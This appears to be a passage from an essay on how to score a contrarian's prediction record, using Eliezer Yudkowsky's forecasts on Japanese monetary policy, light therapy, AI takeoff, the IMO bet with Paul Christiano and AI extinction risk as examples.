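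Other readers doubted that the Bank's policy was a test of the prediction, because Sumner and Yudkowsky wanted enough new money to produce inflation, and very little inflation followed. On this view, the entry shouldn't count, and Yudkowsky's mistake was to mark it as a win. Barnett disagreed, arguing that the Bank had made a large change in the recommended direction, and that if the old policy was costing trillions, even a partial correction should have had a visible effect. Another reader pointed out that Sumner's theory concerns nominal GDP, which includes inflation, so real growth was the wrong measure.

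Later estimates of the effect are modest. In a 2024 speech, *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, Kuroda's successor, Kazuo Ueda, described the Bank's review of its own policies and said that the unconventional measures had raised economic activity and prices "to some extent", through channels that remain uncertain. investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024) reports the review's estimate that large-scale easing raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8%. If that applied every year to an economy of about $5 trillion, it would come to $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or less than $1 trillion over a decade.

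The Bank was evaluating its own work, but outside research points the same way. In *わが国の非伝統的金融政策の効果* (2025), Aoki and the academic economist Kozo Ueda survey studies of the Bank's unconventional policies. Many find positive effects. For bond purchases large enough to raise commercial banks' deposits at the Bank by 10%, the estimated effects on output range from nothing significant to about 3%. Aoki and Ueda also warn that isolating the effect of monetary policy is extremely hard.

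Yudkowsky was probably right that looser money would help and wrong about how much the Bank's programme would achieve. How to score this in his record depends on a rule he never wrote down. He would have lost if he had predicted 2% inflation, but won narrowly if he had predicted faster real growth than the earlier average, since growth from 2013 to 2017 was about 1% a year. A prediction about the policy Sumner wanted would arguably be void.

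### 130 light bulbs

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. An hour a day in front of a small light box had not helped, but a winter trip to Chile had. Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light, spent about $600, and hung 65 bulbs in the living room and 65 in her bedroom. At roughly 800 lumens each, they gave about 100,000 lumens in total. Her symptoms mostly disappeared that first winter. The next winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights, they only partly disappeared.

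This is quite good evidence that the light helped Brienne. Other treatment had failed, and the benefit shrank when she had less light, although one person's depression can also change for other reasons. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "moderately surprised" if the treatment worked reliably for other people, but he predicted that it would work often enough to be worth trying for people with severe, treatment-resistant depression.

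The book inspired a trial, and Yudkowsky helped the researchers find funding. In *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned patients to spend either at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home or 30 minutes a day in front of a standard 10,000-lux light box, for four weeks. All 62 patients who started treatment were still available after four weeks. Symptoms improved considerably, and by similar amounts, in both groups. Within the bright-room group, patients with more intense light improved more, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

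Whether this counts for or against Yudkowsky again depends on what he predicted. If he had predicted that flooding a room with light would beat a light box for the average patient, the trial would count against him, but only weakly, because a trial with about 31 patients in each group would often miss a difference smaller than 0.7 standard deviations. His actual prediction was about people like Brienne, so a fair test would recruit patients for whom light boxes had already failed.

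In *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025) plan to compare at least six hours a day of parallel, sun-like beams with a light box. An LED with a curved reflector behind it produces the beams. This newer trial may show whether that kind of light works better, but only the protocol has been published so far.

Yudkowsky also found no published study of the idea and suspected that no researcher had ever formally tested it. In the comments on *Inadequacy and Modesty*, a reader guessed that somebody probably had, but that the result had never reached family doctors. The reader was largely right. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life* traces "light rooms" to the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, where scientists built them to measure light doses accurately and later adapted them for treatment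 studies. *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* reports a randomised trial with milder cases, in which 13 of 24 treated people improved by at least half, against none of 24 in the control group. The treatment took place in special rooms rather than homes lit all day, so someone could still defend Yudkowsky's guess. To prevent that, he would have had to write down beforehand how similar an earlier study must be to count.

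### Which claims get a result

Yudkowsky introduces both the Bank of Japan and the light bulbs as "cherry-picked", so they can't substitute for a record. But even a contrarian who wrote down every claim would have a selection problem, because only some of the claims would be tested. Yudkowsky concedes that a defender of modesty could call Japan "the unfairest test imaginable". Governments rarely try his proposals, and the ones they do try are the most respectable.

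A reader's example shows how much this could matter. You propose 50 policies, the government adopts 10, and 8 work well. But 30 of the 50 would have been utterly stupid, as any expert could have told you. Your visible success rate is 80%, while at most 40% of your ideas were any good. Another reader replied that this would still be impressive, because if experts can reliably spot the stupid ideas, you can ask them to remove those and then push for the rest. That is a sensible use of your talent, but it depends on the experts' judgment, so the 80% doesn't justify overruling them. The same reader added that your 80% is meaningful only if far fewer than 80% of similar policies succeed once a government adopts them.

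A third reader suggested conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on Japan's growth if the Bank adopts a policy and, separately, if it doesn't. Bets are void if their condition isn't met. You could then score yourself against a public probability for each proposal. The market would not remove the selection, because your bets on what a policy would achieve still pay out only if someone adopts it.

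In private life you choose which ideas to test, but the ones that look good may rarely be good. A reader of *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* raised this point, and suspects that society finds neglected improvements much as venture capitalists find successful companies, by making many attempts of which a few succeed. Each attempt could then be a bad bet for the person making it. If a test costs $600 and one idea in fifty works, each success costs $30,000. That might be worth paying to end a crippling depression but not to cure dandruff. Finding your own figure requires a log of each idea, entered when it first looks promising, and of what its test cost. Yudkowsky's log would include the ketogenic drink and the Shangri-La diet, neither of which worked for him.

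### Scoring disputes by your own opinion

When you never learn the result, it is easy to count your own verdict as the right one. The philosopher Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, explains why this is a mistake. Suppose you and a friend judge who won each of a long series of horse races, and nobody tells you the results. You start out thinking that you are equally good at it, but whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you would be almost certain that you had the better record. You would have become convinced that you were the better judge just by noticing that your friend kept disagreeing with you.

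Elga calls this absurd and concludes that you should have given your friend's judgments the same weight as your own. It would be just as absurd even if you had judged the races better, because comparing your answers gave you no evidence that you had.

Yudkowsky comes close to this mistake when he writes that in 2015 the European Central Bank was repeating Japan's error and doing trillions of euros of damage. That may have been true, but he was again applying the theory he already held. Counting it as a second success would mean using one side's opinion to decide who was right.

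Elga allows you to give less weight to someone's judgment if your reason for distrusting it is independent of the question in dispute. If you already believed that your friend thinks badly in hot weather, and would be wrong in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, you can be 80% confident that you are right when you next disagree on a hot day. Inadequacy analysis could work the same way. Before studying a question, you would note whether the experts' incentives are good or bad, and then base your confidence on how often you were right in past disputes of that kind.

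Independent reasons are harder to find in politics and ethics. In another of Elga's examples, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Elga thinks Ann may therefore give Beth's view less weight. He considers the objection that Ann is just assuming she is right about those questions too. He answers that her views on them make up so much of her moral outlook that, once she sets them aside, she has no definite opinion of Beth's reliability.

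This may excuse Ann from giving up her convictions, but it gives her nothing to put in a record. A contrarian who marks economists down for their "errors" on related questions also has nothing to record, unless events have settled those questions in a way the economists would accept. So the rule in each entry should be one that someone on the other side would agree to before the outcome is known, and someone other than you should apply it when the date comes.

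## What a record can say about contrarian views on AI risk

Yudkowsky tells you to use your own wins and losses to learn when you can trust yourself. Critics have used his record to decide how far other people should trust his warnings about AI. That is harder, because you know which of your old mistakes you have learned from, but an outsider sees only what you published and has to guess whether you still think the same way.

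### Which views are still contrarian

The idea that AI could cause human extinction is no longer contrarian. In 2023 the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement calling reducing that risk a global priority. But most experts who have estimated the risk consider it fairly low. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

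Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if companies keep developing AI as they are now. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put this view into the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He has been reluctant to give a figure. In late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how likely some unexpected "miracle" was to save humanity. According to the transcript they published, Yudkowsky answered that he would probably not publish a probability if he had one, then conceded that it was below 10%. Some other alignment researchers put the risk of extinction above 50%, but near-certainty is still a contrarian view.

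### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on AI risk. Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky often warns against deferring to him. But many readers, especially newcomers, do so anyway.

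Two of Garfinkel's six examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it. The institute that became MIRI originally set out to build a superintelligent AI before that could happen. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

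The third example is a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself and then improve explosively. Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated content mattered more. Garfinkel thinks the following decade fit Hanson's view better, since progress took huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel is less fair when he writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In the passage Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky says this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after some years of slower improvement.

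Two more examples concern arguments for AI risk that Garfinkel considers weaker than Yudkowsky made them sound. Events have not settled whether the arguments are good, and Garfinkel tells readers to ignore these examples if they reject his criticisms. Counting them as misses would be the mistake Elga described, scoring a dispute by assuming your own side is right. The last example is that, as far as Garfinkel knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken the earlier misses into account.

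Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and expected a full review to look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that Yudkowsky had acted on a dramatic and overconfident belief at every stage of his career, and picked the examples that came to mind. He wrote that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or dropped it. He might also remove one of the two examples about arguments, and he narrowed his point about takeoff to say that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good grounds for high confidence in a sudden one. He still thinks Yudkowsky has a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions.

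A list of Yudkowsky's misses shows that he has been confidently wrong about an imminent technological catastrophe before. This matters to anyone who believes his current warning mainly because he gives it. His hit rate can't be calculated from the list, since it leaves out the predictions he got right.

### Replies to Garfinkel

One reader compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's school essays. On his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and he had described the 2001 dates as only a guess that depended on funding. Garfinkel answers that few students start an organisation and devote years to it because they expect a new technology to kill everyone within a decade. Another reader pointed out that disavowing a prediction doesn't erase it from your record. That is right, but outsiders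 can learn less from an old failed prediction if the person has since changed how they make predictions.

Before Garfinkel wrote, Yudkowsky had discussed his own early forecasts in an essay written partly as a dialogue. It mentions "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected superhuman AI in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky says that hardly anyone around him was then putting probability distributions on forecasts, and that he had not yet read the research on biased judgment. He also credits his younger self with making forecasts clear enough that he could notice they were wrong. His account explains why the old forecasts were so precise, but not why they were so alarming, which is the tendency that worries Garfinkel.

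The takeoff example is still in dispute. The reader who complained about school essays thinks Yudkowsky was roughly right in 2008 and still expects sudden jumps. Hanson also had misses, such as praising Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end. Neither debater wrote down what would count as winning, so each side's supporters can still choose the parts of history that suit them.

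Other readers objected to discussing Yudkowsky himself, since he had published his arguments. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky similarly writes that you should show an idea is wrong before you speculate about the flawed thinking behind it. Garfinkel agrees that arguments matter more and has criticised Yudkowsky's elsewhere. But he says that if he had only ten hours to study the risks of nanotechnology, he would spend much of that time finding out what informed people believe. Anyone who does that is using other people's judgment as evidence, so they need to know how good it has been.

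### Other entries in the record

In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had "shifted a lot" because of deep learning and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess. He thought his mistake in 2008 was to concentrate on AI that rewrites itself, because that was his most powerful answer to Hanson. He had missed that AI could also advance quickly in a more boring way, by using far more computing power. He blamed himself for paying too much attention to an audience that was agreeing with Hanson. He still thinks a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself explosively, so he considers his argument correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that the argument was incorrect because it had assumed nothing else would matter first.

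Yudkowsky reports a similar loss in *Inadequate Equilibria*. His friend John, who had questioned his views on Japan, won money from him by betting that AI would improve on certain measures faster than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky expected too much of AI in 2001 and too little when he bet against John, so moving all his dates later would not be enough to correct his forecasts.

For much of the time in between, there are few predictions to score. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions around 2008 to 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached human-level generality. In another transcript, Yudkowsky answered that none came to mind, and that he isn't supposed to know such things "unless there is a rare flash of predictability." He credited Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, with roughly predicting what the language model GPT-3 would achieve. Yudkowsky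 did suggest that AI without much general intelligence would remain worse at science than a "village idiot", which Ngo called a strong prediction. But they set no test for general intelligence, so if an AI did good science, Yudkowsky could conclude that it must have been generally intelligent.

The strongest point in Yudkowsky's record may be his choice of subject. Before 2015, he writes, almost nobody was working on how to align advanced AI with human goals. He did not infer from the lack of academic interest that there was nothing useful to do, and many researchers have since joined him. If he had made the kind of bet Stafforini suggested, that informed people would come to take the problem seriously, he would have won. Ngo thinks this counts for more than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel replies that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of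 whether it is true, and may have taken it seriously early because they were too confident.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's clearest win came against Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI progress to be more gradual. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded their probabilities that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, between 2022 and 2025. The AI had to exist before that year's contest and work under its time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

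Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility, not money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit, because he had thought the event twice as likely as Christiano did. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reproduces its statement, which describes two exam sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that OpenAI's model and Google's Gemini both scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth.

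One reader doubted that OpenAI's announcement met the terms of the bet. Yudkowsky had objected early on to a rule that the AI must be open source, and he and Christiano had never agreed on a full definition. On the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, Christiano had proposed judging both the bet and the market by whether an AI built before the contest could get gold. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

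Yudkowsky won, although he too had thought the event unlikely. Both scored poorly, with Brier scores of 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Christiano had warned that the question mostly tested his intuitions about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on their deeper disagreements.

Even someone who ignored that warning should change their view only slightly. Suppose you gave Yudkowsky's whole picture of AI a 3% chance of being right and Christiano's 97%. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, which raises Yudkowsky's chance to about 6%. He would need ten such wins, on independent questions, to pass 95%.

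### The existential-risk tournament

A much larger test began in the same year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions and included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts, and months of structured debate hardly brought the two groups' forecasts closer together.

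By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred. Three of the questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
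| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. All four results reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so the evidence is probably closer to that of a single question, which on average favours the experts by about 3 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

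The experts were more accurate on AI, but across all 38 questions in the tournament the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in some climate technologies. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. A habit of expecting little change can do well on such questions, but it would have done badly on AI.

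The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. So the results give little reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, and they don't support Yudkowsky's much higher figure either. More questions resolve in 2030.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

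If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to score it. Survivors can score only the forecasts that failed, so whoever gave the lowest probability will always have the best Brier score, even if a higher probability was right.

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win. A sceptic can get round this by paying the pessimist up front and getting the money back with interest if the world survives. The terms would show how confident each side is, but if the pessimist were right, nobody would be left to learn from the result.

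Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore looked for earlier events to bet on. They found none that would resolve "before the end of days," that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, and that they clearly disagreed about. Yudkowsky named some events he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the end was already close.

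Each year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against high estimates of the risk. The chance of surviving five years is 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% if the yearly extinction risk is 1%, and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% if it is 10%, so five safe years favour the lower estimate by only 1.6 to 1. Ten safe years favour it by 2.6 to 1, and the ratio doesn't pass 20 to 1 until the 32nd safe year.

That calculation assumes that the danger has already begun, but Yudkowsky expects it to begin when AI passes some later level of capability. He told Ngo that he expects AI to have little effect on GDP until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy. If so, the years before that point should look safe whether he is right or wrong, so surviving them favours neither side. A believer could also keep raising the level after each new model turned out to be harmless. To rule that out, Yudkowsky would have to say in advance what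 an AI at the dangerous level could do, and how long people would have to survive such an AI before he counted himself wrong.

### Deferring without a score

Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but in his reply to Garfinkel he objects to judging a pioneer by calibration. People who make few bold claims have few misses, and people who adjust their stated views for everyone else's will look better calibrated than someone who reports only his own. Ngo would use Yudkowsky's record to decide which ideas to take seriously, but would not adopt his probabilities.

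Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that people deciding how to spend money do need the probabilities. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic does lasting good only if AI doesn't kill everyone. A 50% risk from AI halves the value of that work, and a 95% risk divides it by 20. Ngo proposed giving each worldview a share of the budget for its supporters to spend on whatever they think most important, so that exact probabilities would matter less. Shah replied that somebody still has to set the shares, and that cutting one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the total budget.

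Since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, people have continued to judge Yudkowsky mainly by his ideas and influence. Duncan Sabien, who worked on the book's publicity, wrote in comments for a broad audience that readers who can assess the arguments don't need to count experts. Sabien added that those who defer to experts should do so reasonably, and that pointing out that some experts doubt Yudkowsky's standing to comment isn't enough.

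*The problem of graceful deference*, an essay on LessWrong, calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from advanced AI, but also says that deferring to him may have done harm. People trying to reduce the risk seem to have put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build such an AI. The essay attributes this to deference, which led many people to make the same mistake at once. Yudkowsky did so much to develop and spread the arguments for AI risk that agreement among people who learned them from him is weaker evidence than the same agreement reached independently.
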